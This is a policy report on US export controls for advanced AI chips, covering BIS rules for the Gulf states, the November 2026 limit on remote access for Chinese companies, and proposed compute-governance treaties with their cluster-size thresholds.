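The move could have ended the licence requirement for every chip buyer in the country. US regulations at the time required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, but BIS enforced this only for the three D groups and for companies headquartered in Macau or D:5 countries such as China. The UAE was no longer in any of those groups, so BIS announced that it would keep enforcing the requirement in the UAE and exempt only the recipients on a new list.

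| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for advanced chips | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed | None |
| G42 and its cloud division, Core42 | Not needed | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Not needed | None |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | – |
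| All others, including other state-owned companies | Needed | – |

The exemption doesn't limit how many chips G42 can buy. Less than eight months earlier, BIS had capped the company at the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s.

The list of American companies closely resembles the short lists considered earlier. It includes six of the seven largest identified chip owners, with SpaceXAI listed as X.AI LLC, but omits the seventh, CoreWeave, as well as Anthropic. Either company would have to apply for a licence or ask BIS to add it to the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on a request to be added, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

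*U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, reported that G42 could buy chips freely for at least nine months. The text of the rule confirms this, since G42's exemption lasts 270 days and then expires automatically unless BIS gives notice of a change.

To keep their status, G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by that date or apply for a new authorisation. The rule doesn't define the phrase. *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) cites American export-control experts who said they had never seen such a requirement and didn't know how G42 could satisfy it. Registering in a US state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake to American investors. The article also suggests a compromise in which a separate American-controlled board would run the most sensitive parts of the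 company. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

### The November 2026 rule in the Gulf

A second rule, effective on 19 November 2026, again requires a licence for advanced chips sent to the UAE, except in transactions that involve only preapproved entities. Little changed for buyers, although Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the requirement as new. BIS had been enforcing the same requirement, with the same kind of exception, since July. That enforcement relied on a worldwide licence requirement that the new rule repealed, so BIS had to write a separate one for the UAE.

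Other parts of the rule have more practical effect on G42. BIS now limits how much computing power a data center in any country can provide remotely to Chinese companies without a licence. G42's place on the UAE list doesn't exempt it, because approval under the July rule doesn't override licence requirements based on who uses a chip and how. The limit also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after its chips have arrived, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters must ask the data center how it screens its customers, and if it refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of any prohibited use.

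The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also put pressure on the Emirati government. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties, including a downgrade in the export control system. For the UAE, that could mean losing its place in group A:5.

### Saudi Arabia's position

Saudi Arabia received the same approval as the UAE in November 2025, but the July 2026 change did not cover it. Semafor reports that no other Middle Eastern country has the UAE's new status. Saudi Arabia remains in group D:4, and the November rule restores the licence requirement for that group. BIS exempts many American-owned buyers in five other countries, such as Malaysia, but does not exempt those in group D:4 countries. An American company building a data center in Saudi Arabia therefore presumably needs a licence that it wouldn't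 need in Abu Dhabi.

Humain's plans go far beyond its known approval. In October 2026 it expanded its Nvidia order to about 27,000 chips. The 6,000 B300s are due by the end of the year, and about 21,000 chips of the newer Vera Rubin generation should follow from mid-2027. The B300s fit within a limit of 35,000 GB300s. The Vera Rubin chips would bring the order above it if each counted as more than

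(35,000 − 6,000) ÷ 21,000 ≈ 1.4 GB300s.

They almost certainly do, since each draws about 1.4 times as much power as a B300 and newer chips usually do more calculations per watt. Humain would then need another approval, unless it has already received one. The whole order is 84 megawatts, or 5% of the 1.7 gigawatts that Humain wants in 2027.

That dependence gives the United States considerable influence. Humain aims to reach more than 6 gigawatts by 2034 and intends to sign up customers before it builds, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). A customer choosing between Saudi Arabia and another country will want to know whether the chips can arrive on time. If BIS stopped issuing licences, Humain could lose tenants and financing long before its existing chips became obsolete.

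### Published and unpublished conditions

The published conditions mainly concern who receives the chips. A shipment to the UAE is exempt only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list. The same restriction applies to transfers within the country, so G42 can't pass its chips to an unlisted Emirati company without a licence. The November rule added the limit on Chinese customers.

The November 2025 approvals required G42 and Humain to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Commerce Department said that BIS was discussing these requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance, but it didn't describe them. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the companies have to admit inspectors to their data centers, report the serial numbers of their chips or check who rents them.

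Later statements add little. G42 told EnterpriseAM that it would comply with "all applicable requirements" and declined to comment further. It had already removed Huawei equipment and sold its stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in 2024, according to *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies* on CoinGape, a cryptocurrency site that relies largely on Bloomberg's reporting. Humain's announcements in October and November 2026 dealt with capacity, customers and financing. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who monitors trade in sensitive American goods with local authorities, though one officer could hardly track hundreds of thousands of chips.

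BIS was more open about its conditions for China, which it published in the Federal Register (2026) when it allowed sales there of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States, and the recipient has to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether the conditions for G42 and Humain are stricter than these.

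The Middle East Institute, which supports the Gulf sales, wants the Commerce Department to publish common standards for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks of technology to restricted countries. It argues that chipmakers and data-center operators need the certainty of common standards before they invest. Publishing them would also make it easier to judge whether such conditions could work for other large operators. The department could publish any duty to report chip counts or accept inspections, though it would have to keep some details secret, such as the position of cameras and guards.

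The July rule may also have weakened whatever requirements exist. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, but G42 no longer needs one for new chips. The conditions on the 2025 approval presumably still apply to chips G42 bought under it. To impose conditions on later purchases, BIS would need another agreement with G42, and it has not announced one.

### How firmly the United States can hold to its terms

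Conditions on the Gulf sales should be enforceable because there are few buyers, their data centers are large and easy to spot, and they need a steady supply of new chips from companies that must obey US law. A buyer caught diverting chips to China could lose access to the next generation. G42's break with Huawei and ByteDance suggests that this kind of pressure works. Its talks about selling a majority stake suggest the same, since few companies would consider giving up their national ownership unless they had a great deal to lose.

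In 2026 the United States loosened its conditions on chip sales to the UAE, which shows how easily a government can give up its own leverage. Emirati officials had lobbied for easier access since the Biden administration, and they succeeded after the UAE joined the American war against Iran, carrying out dozens of airstrikes and intercepting hundreds of missiles. According to the Hindustan Times, they approached the White House directly and cited India, which had gained better trade terms after becoming a major defence partner. An American official told the newspaper that the war had shown the UAE to be a reliable ally.

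Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that the UAE's help against Iran doesn't show that it can "keep a data center secure". Other critics object to building so much computing power outside the United States, whoever controls it. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion as one reason for the change, but it published no evidence that G42 had met the 2025 security requirements. The critics quoted in the article didn't identify any chips that G42 had diverted.

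The Trump family's business interests have made the decision harder to judge. Shortly before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. Democrats in Congress see a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that he had not discussed the chips with the family or the company's executives.

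G42's exemption expires in April 2027, which preserves some of the leverage. But the expiry applies only to new purchases, and G42 could buy heavily before then. Letting the exemption lapse could also hurt American interests. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and American military bases in the UAE have become more important since the war began. Because the UAE is an ally, a threat to cut it off is less credible than the same threat against a company with no government behind it.

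Saudi Arabia's experience supports the view that diplomacy decided the outcome. Humain and G42 had the same limit and, as far as the public announcement shows, the same security requirements. Commerce lifted only G42's limit, citing mainly the UAE's military and commercial ties with the United States. A safeguard inside the chips would be harder to trade away, since removing it from installed hardware would take more than a new regulation, though a government could still stop requiring it in future shipments.

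### Naming buyers in a rule

BIS's list shows that a government can regulate large chip buyers by name without licensing every sale. An exporter can check a dozen names much more easily than it can assess an unfamiliar customer, and BIS can concentrate on the remaining applicants. The approach can work with foreign buyers too, provided they need American chips, but it would give Washington little leverage over a company that could use Huawei's chips instead.

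However, a company's name is a poor guide to who controls the chips, because its owners can change. Humain's ownership changed within a year of its approval. The oil company Saudi Aramco acquired 49% on 1 November 2026, leaving the sovereign wealth fund with 51%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. This probably made little difference to security, because the Saudi state controls both shareholders. A sale of G42 to American investors would matter more. US courts would gain authority over the owners, but the chips would remain in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati government controls access to the site.

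Several companies may also share a site, as they do in the United States. Humain is a developer of a planned campus in Oxagon, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The infrastructure company DataVolt will own and operate the facility, and the neocloud Nebius has a preliminary agreement to use up to 50 megawatts, enough to power about 21,000 B300s, or 54,000 H100e. A licence in Humain's name might not cover these chips if Nebius bought them, and conditions on Humain would not necessarily bind DataVolt's staff.

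BIS's list also omits the amount of hardware, which matters most for frontier training. The 2025 approvals limited each company to too few chips to complete one reference run in 100 days. Under the July rule, G42 could acquire enough chips for ten such runs in that time without crossing any published threshold. Tracking frontier training capacity would require each listed company to report how many chips it has and where they are. The unpublished requirements may include such a duty.

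Wilkins reports that the United States approved the sale of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar on 23 November 2026. Up to 200,000 are for data centers owned by American companies, and the rest are for QAI, Qatar's state-owned AI company. If QAI's 100,000 chips are comparable to the B300, they amount to about 250,000 H100e, enough for 1.7 reference runs. A regulator could cover the main state-backed buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar by adding three companies, G42, Humain and QAI, to its list, though it would need each government's cooperation to inspect their sites.

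## Rules and treaty proposals that draw a line by cluster size or owner

BIS's list for the UAE names companies but sets no hardware limits. Other rules and proposals set limits by computing power, ranging from 16 H100s to about 100,000. The limits differ so much because some are meant to deny computing power to a rival country, others to observe frontier training, and others to halt it.

### The November 2026 limit on renting to Chinese companies

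For several years, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the most advanced American chips could rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). US law seemed to allow the rentals. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export rules didn't cover providing computing power over a network.

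The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the practice. It is an interim final rule, so it has legal force while BIS collects public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing chip controls.

Under its main provision, a seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries. These are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and about 20 others. The National Law Review puts an H100 at 15,832 TPP, so the limit is

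12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s,

or 95 servers with eight chips each. With newer hardware it takes only 223 B300s, which fit in four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The reference run would need about 190 times as much computing power.

Only the computing power that restricted companies receive counts toward the limit. A data center with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese customers and stay under the limit, but a data center with only 1,000 would exceed it by renting them 800. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers" that share resources and balance workloads as one system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves restricted customers.

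BIS also claims that some rentals were already illegal. It interprets a 2023 control as covering any data center where a restricted company bought the chips or uses more than half of the computing power. A Chinese company renting 600 of the 1,000 H100s at a small site would be below the new limit but would violate the 2023 control. If it rented 1,000 of the 100,000 H100s at a large site, only the new limit would apply. BIS encourages companies that violated the 2023 control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and The National Law Review mocks them as a retroactive ban.

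### Customer checks

Under the rule, a seller "knows" about a prohibited use if it is aware of a high probability of one. The screening records the seller gets from the data center must cover who owns or controls each customer, directly or indirectly.

The checks have to cover more than the company that signs the contract. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers elsewhere that train models for a restricted company or supply it with models. A startup in Singapore that rented 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese client would therefore count toward the limit, even if the client never used the chips itself.

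A data center that takes on such customers later needs its own licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Sellers that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the licence requirement, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of American parts doesn't apply.

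Many more operators have to answer questions about their customers than need a licence. Any foreign data center that wants new American chips may have to show sellers who its customers are, even if none of them is Chinese. Sellers keep most of these records themselves but must be able to give them to BIS. They don't have to report a customer that rents 145,000 H100s for a frontier training run unless that customer has ties to a restricted country.

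### The recommender exemption and the 90-day deadline

Data centers can exceed the limit if restricted companies use the computing power only for commercial recommender systems. Systems that generate text, images, video or software don't qualify. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power the customer gets and what checks the supplier made.

The exemption could help Chinese shopping and social media companies, but they could switch the chips to training, as they could under an exemption for inference. The exemption's legal status is also unclear. Katten found that the rule's introduction conflicts with the exemption in its text by giving operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence.

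Data centers that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. BIS threatens "future export restrictions" if they continue without one. It will review applications case by case, although its default is to refuse most direct chip sales to the same companies. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't explained what it will consider or what happens to a data center that applies in time but doesn't receive a licence before the deadline.

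### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the recipient plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The Legal 500 counts about 45 countries subject to such a requirement, including these five.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in the five countries if the seller files monthly reports. The reports must include the companies involved and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity, according to a summary of the rule in The National Law Review (2026). BIS could use them to track how much new hardware each American company places in Malaysia, for example, but they won't show what the company already had there.

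The exemption doesn't remove the limit on renting to Chinese companies. Oracle could import chips into Malaysia without a licence under the provision for the five countries, but the limit would still apply if it rented more than the equivalent of 758 H100s there to ByteDance. This is because the rule has no exception for data centers that American companies run abroad, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

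Malaysia is planning its own disclosure requirement. Its trade minister said in November that data centers would have to report their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Import records could help identify who owns the chips at DayOne's Nusajaya site.

### What the rule leaves out

According to The National Law Review, the rule does not cover data centers in the United States because a chip installed there has not been exported. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's survey are all in the United States. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 chips at one of them without triggering the November limit, though other US laws might apply.

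BIS's authority over rentals abroad is uncertain too. BIS routinely licenses exports, but the rule also governs what foreign companies do with chips they already have. According to WilmerHale, BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it explicit power over remote access. Congress hasn't passed it. A court might uphold the licence requirement for new shipments but reject it for installed chips. Even then, BIS could pressure an operator by refusing to license its next purchase.

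### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The November 2026 rule formally repealed BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a much broader system that the Biden administration had introduced in its last days. The framework expanded the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework, and it never did.

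The framework divided the world into tiers. A favoured group of fewer than 20 countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, had the easiest access. Buyers in many other countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. At 15,832 TPP each, that is

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700 H100s.

A university or startup could have used this exemption for a modest cluster, but a company building a frontier cluster would have needed 85 such allowances for the reference run.

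Even within the favoured group, recipients in some large transactions had to commit not to pass the chips, or access to them, to anyone outside the group. Hogan Lovells reports that they had to give BIS this commitment before shipment if the total exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

Large operators could instead apply for approved status. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* had created this option for data centers in 2024, so that trusted operators could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company with the broadest form of approval had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the favoured group and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies with this approval also had to keep at least half in the United States.

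Because these limits were percentages, they would have let the largest owners build very large clusters abroad. Google, with 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, could have placed 350,000 in a single country outside the favoured group, enough for more than two reference runs. An approved company with 500,000 H100e could have placed only 35,000 there. The limits would have kept most computing power in favoured countries while still allowing frontier clusters elsewhere.

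### Location checks and reporting duties

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, draws its line by type of chip and sets no minimum cluster size. As introduced, it would require even a single advanced chip to have a means of verifying its location before it could be exported, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Licence holders would also have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. Chips that stayed in the United States would be exempt, which would leave out most of the largest known clusters. The November 2026 rule relies on customer records rather than location checks.

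President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about any networked cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule didn't replace the reporting duty, since the new monthly reports cover only shipments to American companies in five countries.

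### The proposed Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024), a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed an international system modeled on the treaties that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. An international agency would set standards for how countries regulate frontier AI and check whether they comply. To encourage countries to regulate, a Secure Chips Agreement would bar those without certified regulation from importing advanced chips.

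The agreement would start with a unique identifier for each advanced chip and a register of who has it. Next, participating countries would document every change of ownership and conduct random audits. Features built into the chips would come later, followed by closer links to the agency's monitoring of frontier AI. The register would include small owners because their chips can move to large ones. However, companies that train frontier models would have the heavier duties.

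Belfield expects those duties to concern only 5–10 of the world's biggest companies, close to the eight likely to own a million H100e each by the end of 2026. National regulators would set a threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run and raise it over time so that it still covered only a few. Under the reference run's assumptions, a run at that threshold needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

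The proposal relies on countries wanting foreign chips enough to accept inspections. Most do, but ChinaTalk estimates that half of the computing power inside China already comes from Chinese-made chips, which weakens the offer to the country where it matters most. Belfield also concedes that the case would be much weaker if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power.

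### A treaty with a limit of 16 chips

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers artificial superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

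The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, a five-hundredth of the reference run. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two servers. A single server with eight B300s, about 20 H100e, would exceed the limit.

A calculation shows how the limit relates to the ban on training. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.46×10^19 operations a day, so 16 of them would need

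10^24 ÷ (16 × 3.46×10^19) ≈ 1,800 days,

or nearly five years, to reach the prohibited size. About 290 H100s could do it in 100 days. The difference gives inspectors time to find a violator, and it also allows for somebody secretly combining several small clusters. The same 16 chips could reach 10^22 operations in 18 days, so the chip limit alone wouldn't prevent unapproved runs of that size.

Scher and colleagues also want a margin for better training methods. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over two and a half years, 16 chips could do work that takes 290 today. The draft therefore restricts research that would make training more efficient. They warn that without such restrictions, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centers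 would no longer be enough.

Scher and colleagues' argument applies directly to targeted coverage because they see danger in the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as in their share of the total. A treaty that covered 99% of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would have left out 200,000, enough for nearly 700 prohibited runs at once if the chips were in suitable clusters. For the same reason, Scher and colleagues reject a system that monitors only newly made chips or relies on owners to volunteer.

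The draft depends on the belief that even a small chance of superintelligence causing extinction justifies halting its development. A government that wanted only to test new models before release would have little reason to inspect every pair of servers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist and describe its numbers as best guesses that need more study. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures between countries.

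### Why the lines are so far apart

The table estimates the largest number of operators that could cross each line. For most rows, the estimate is the 4.4 million H100e held outside the seven largest identified owners at the end of 2025, divided by the line, plus those seven owners. For the November rule, it is the number of H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates at about one million, divided by 758.

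| Instrument | Line in H100s | What counts | Maximum number of operators | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | 16 | Chips kept together outside monitored facilities | 260,000 | Proposal |
| November 2026 rule | 758 | Computing power provided to restricted companies | 1,300 | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule, yearly exemption | 1,700 | One buyer's imports in a year | 2,600 | Rescinded |
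| 10^26-operation threshold backed by Belfield | 29,000 | Chips needed for a 100-day run | 160 | Proposal |
| Executive Order 14110 | 50,000–100,000 | Chips in one networked cluster | 51–95 | Revoked |
| Reference run | 145,000 | Chips needed for a 100-day run | 37 | Yardstick |

The real numbers must be far lower than these maximums, as with the earlier maximum of 37. The AI Diffusion Rule's geographical limits would have reduced its number further. The table omits the Secure Chips Agreement and the Chip Security Act because neither exempts small clusters.

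A government that wants to deny computing power to a rival has reason to set a low limit, since the rival can use chips for inference and research as well as for frontier training. Even a limit of 758 H100s would let a Chinese company train a fairly capable model. That many chips can perform about 2.6×10^24 operations in 100 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in early 2025, took about 4×10^24, which a company just below the limit could match in five months. The company could also rent 750 H100s at each of ten unlinked data centers and use all 7,500 for inference without exceeding the limit at any of them.

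A threshold for observing frontier training has to be much higher than the November rule's 758 H100s. If a regulator applied that figure to chip owners, it might have to supervise as many as 5,800 of them instead of 37. None of the additional owners could carry out the reference run in 100 days with its own chips. The lower threshold would help only against owners who pooled their chips or took much longer to finish the run.

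A halt needs the lowest cluster-size threshold because a single violation could defeat its purpose. Inspectors would have to find every cluster capable of a prohibited training run, including those in companies and countries that have never trained a frontier model. They would naturally start with the few dozen largest owners, but the treaty would have to cover smaller owners too.

The thresholds also need to change in different directions as technology improves. A regulator who wants to observe only the frontier has to raise the threshold as training runs grow. Governments maintaining a halt would have to lower it whenever more efficient methods made smaller clusters dangerous. BIS's limit stays at 12 million TPP unless BIS changes it, but it takes fewer chips of each new generation to reach it. An operator that could rent out 757 H100s without a licence can rent out only 222 B300s.

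## The arguments for and against leaving smaller holders out

Rules for a few dozen operators would exempt nearly everyone else who owns AI chips. Supporters argue that this approach would be cheap to run and would spare small users. Critics doubt that the exempt chips would stay harmless, and some distrust the companies and governments that would run the system.

### Fewer sites and companies to deal with

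With a short list, a regulator has fewer companies to negotiate with and fewer sites to inspect. There is no good public count of AI chip buyers, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites 2023 data center estimates by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. They put the number of data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, at 335 to 1,325, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000.

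Epoch AI's survey included about 25 sites large enough for the reference run. Inspecting every data center above 10 megawatts would mean visiting 13 to 53 times as many sites, and inspecting every one above 0.1 megawatts, 400 to 1,200 times as many. These ratios probably overstate how much work inspectors would avoid by leaving out smaller sites, because many data centers hold few AI chips or none. But Pilz and Heim's count of data centers probably misses many in China and many that companies run for themselves.

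An international inspectorate could manage a few hundred sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. The cost argument is therefore much stronger against a rule that covers clusters of 100 chips or more than against one that starts at 10,000.

Small clusters are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect that authorities could easily locate clusters of 100,000 chips and probably those of 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. A cluster of 1,000 H100s draws about 1 megawatt, and a regulator looking for it in electricity records would have to distinguish it from large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses.

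Regulators may not have the staff for such a search. Ball (2025) wrote in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that BIS lacked the funding to enforce the existing chip controls properly and relied on outdated computer systems.

### Security staff, suppliers and installed chips

Large operators already do some of what a rule would require. Cloud companies spend heavily on physical security and cybersecurity, and keep billing records of each customer's use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a regulatory threshold, without needing to look at the customer's data or code.

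But having security staff doesn't guarantee good security. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

Large operators also need a steady supply of new chips, which a government could threaten to withhold. Belfield suggests letting companies accumulate huge clusters only if they accept oversight. That threat would have little effect on a university that bought its servers years ago and doesn't plan to replace them soon.

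Safeguards that manufacturers have to build into chips would not cover the chips already in use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing secure on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years and producing enough new chips might take another four. They are optimistic that owners could instead retrofit existing chips in one or two years, if authorities already knew where the chips were. Meanwhile, inspectors could install cameras, tamper-evident seals and limits on network bandwidth at existing large data centers. Scher and colleagues would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100e into larger facilities, where their owners could still use them remotely.

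*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) favours sensors and separate security chips that inspectors could add alongside existing AI chips. The regulator wouldn't have to trust the AI chips themselves, and the makers of the added devices could design them for security from the start. But the devices would give limited precision. Monitoring all the traffic between chips would also require changes to advanced networking hardware, some of which manufacturers package with the AI chips. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator would have to share the key.

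Leaving out smaller holders reduces the number of places to retrofit much more than the number of chips. The seven largest identified owners had about 15.6 million of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so making a device for each of their chips would still be a huge manufacturing project. Concentrated ownership would help more if the equipment covered a whole building.

### Sparing universities and small companies

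Other areas of law commonly exempt small organizations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the US Fair Labor Standards Act, which exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from its record-keeping duties. Belfield expects compliance to cost frontier AI developers a small fraction of what they spend on development, but the same paperwork could take up much of a university laboratory's time.

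Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that a threshold of 10^26 operations would affect only large companies, because renting enough compute would cost at least $100 million. They wrote that no university laboratory or startup would be operating at that level. This is no longer true of startups, since Reflection AI rents more than enough chips for a 100-day run of that size.

Ball argues that a fixed threshold eventually reaches smaller companies that may be unable to comply. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year. A yearly review would protect small companies only if the regulator were willing to raise the threshold, and officials may hesitate to release a company from rules it already follows.

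### What it would cost to split a frontier run

The most practical objection to exempting smaller holders is that developers and buyers would move to holders just below the threshold. A frontier developer could try to avoid the rule by splitting one training run among several exempt holders, but this would be expensive and hard to keep secret.

Renting chips for the reference run would cost about $700 million, whether they came from one owner or a hundred. But splitting the run across sites would waste computing time because the links between them are slower. No reliable public figure exists for this loss at frontier scale. If the chips lost half their useful computing time, the developer would need 290,000 of them to finish on schedule, at a cost of $1.4 billion.

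The number of suppliers depends on the threshold. If every exempt holder had almost as many chips as the threshold allowed and rented out all of them, the developer would need at least

145,000 ÷ threshold

holders, or twice as many if half the computing time were lost. Each of them might report the unusual order. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has an independent 5% chance of doing so. With 15 holders, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95^15, or about 46%.

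| Threshold for exemption | Holders needed | Holders needed with half the time lost | Chance that nobody reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 2 | 3 | 86–90% |
| 10,000 H100e | 15 | 29 | 23–46% |
| 1,000 H100e | 145 | 290 | Below 0.1% |
| 16 H100e | 9,063 | 18,125 | Practically zero |

Real holders would have fewer chips than the maximum, and other customers to serve, so the developer would need more holders. Coordination is therefore a serious obstacle if the threshold is 10,000 H100e or lower, but a weak one at 100,000. Better decentralised training methods would reduce the lost time but not the number of contracts. Sastry and colleagues expected such a run to remain "enormously resource-intensive" even with these methods.

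Whether a developer would accept these costs depends on what the rule requires. No developer would spend an extra $700 million to avoid filing a report, unless the report would expose something more damaging. A ban or a strict cap creates a much stronger incentive to pay. After US export controls denied Chinese companies the best chips, many turned to renting chips abroad. Ball describes how the controls grew in about two years from a narrow set of products into a framework for chip exports and large clusters worldwide. A government that starts with a short list and a strict prohibition could face the same pressure to expand its rules.

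Sastry and colleagues mention that ordinary customers might also move to exempt providers because they dislike monitoring. This shift would be partly self-correcting, since a provider that attracted enough of these customers would grow past the threshold and have to comply.

A regulator could try to close the gap by adding up each customer's purchases and rentals. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that sellers report any customer that buys more than a set number of restricted chips within 12 months, along with the customer's ultimate owner. But a seller who wants to protect a sale may not report it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that limits on cluster size are hard to enforce unless auditors can link the use of separate clusters over time.

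Regulators could go further by counting all the compute a developer uses, wherever it is. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says some broader form of compute governance is likely to be necessary. But counting it all would be more intrusive than looking for large training runs, because regulators would have to learn what the compute was for.

This objection is about coverage, so better data could largely settle it. If regulators knew how many chips each exempt holder had and how much computing time is lost when a training run is split, they could calculate whether the exemption was safe. The remaining objections concern fairness and trust, which data about chips wouldn't resolve.

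### Rules that protect the companies they cover

Large companies may influence the rules meant to restrain them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology companies that call for regulation often help to write it and end up with laws that protect them from competitors. Ball adds that this can happen without corruption, because officials tend to defer to the companies they supervise when those companies know more about a technical field.

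An approval process can also favour large companies even if they do no lobbying. *Certified Safe* (2024), which examines government approval of frontier models, notes that companies with many products tend to get approvals faster and need less evidence for each one.

A rule that imposes duties only on the largest holders should directly help their smaller competitors, which avoid the cost of complying. It is more likely to favor the largest holders if being regulated also brings privileges, such as the licence-free chip imports that BIS allows named companies in the UAE. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tax incentives for universities and startups that move their chips into large data centers. Inspectors would then deal with fewer operators, but the largest operators would gain business.

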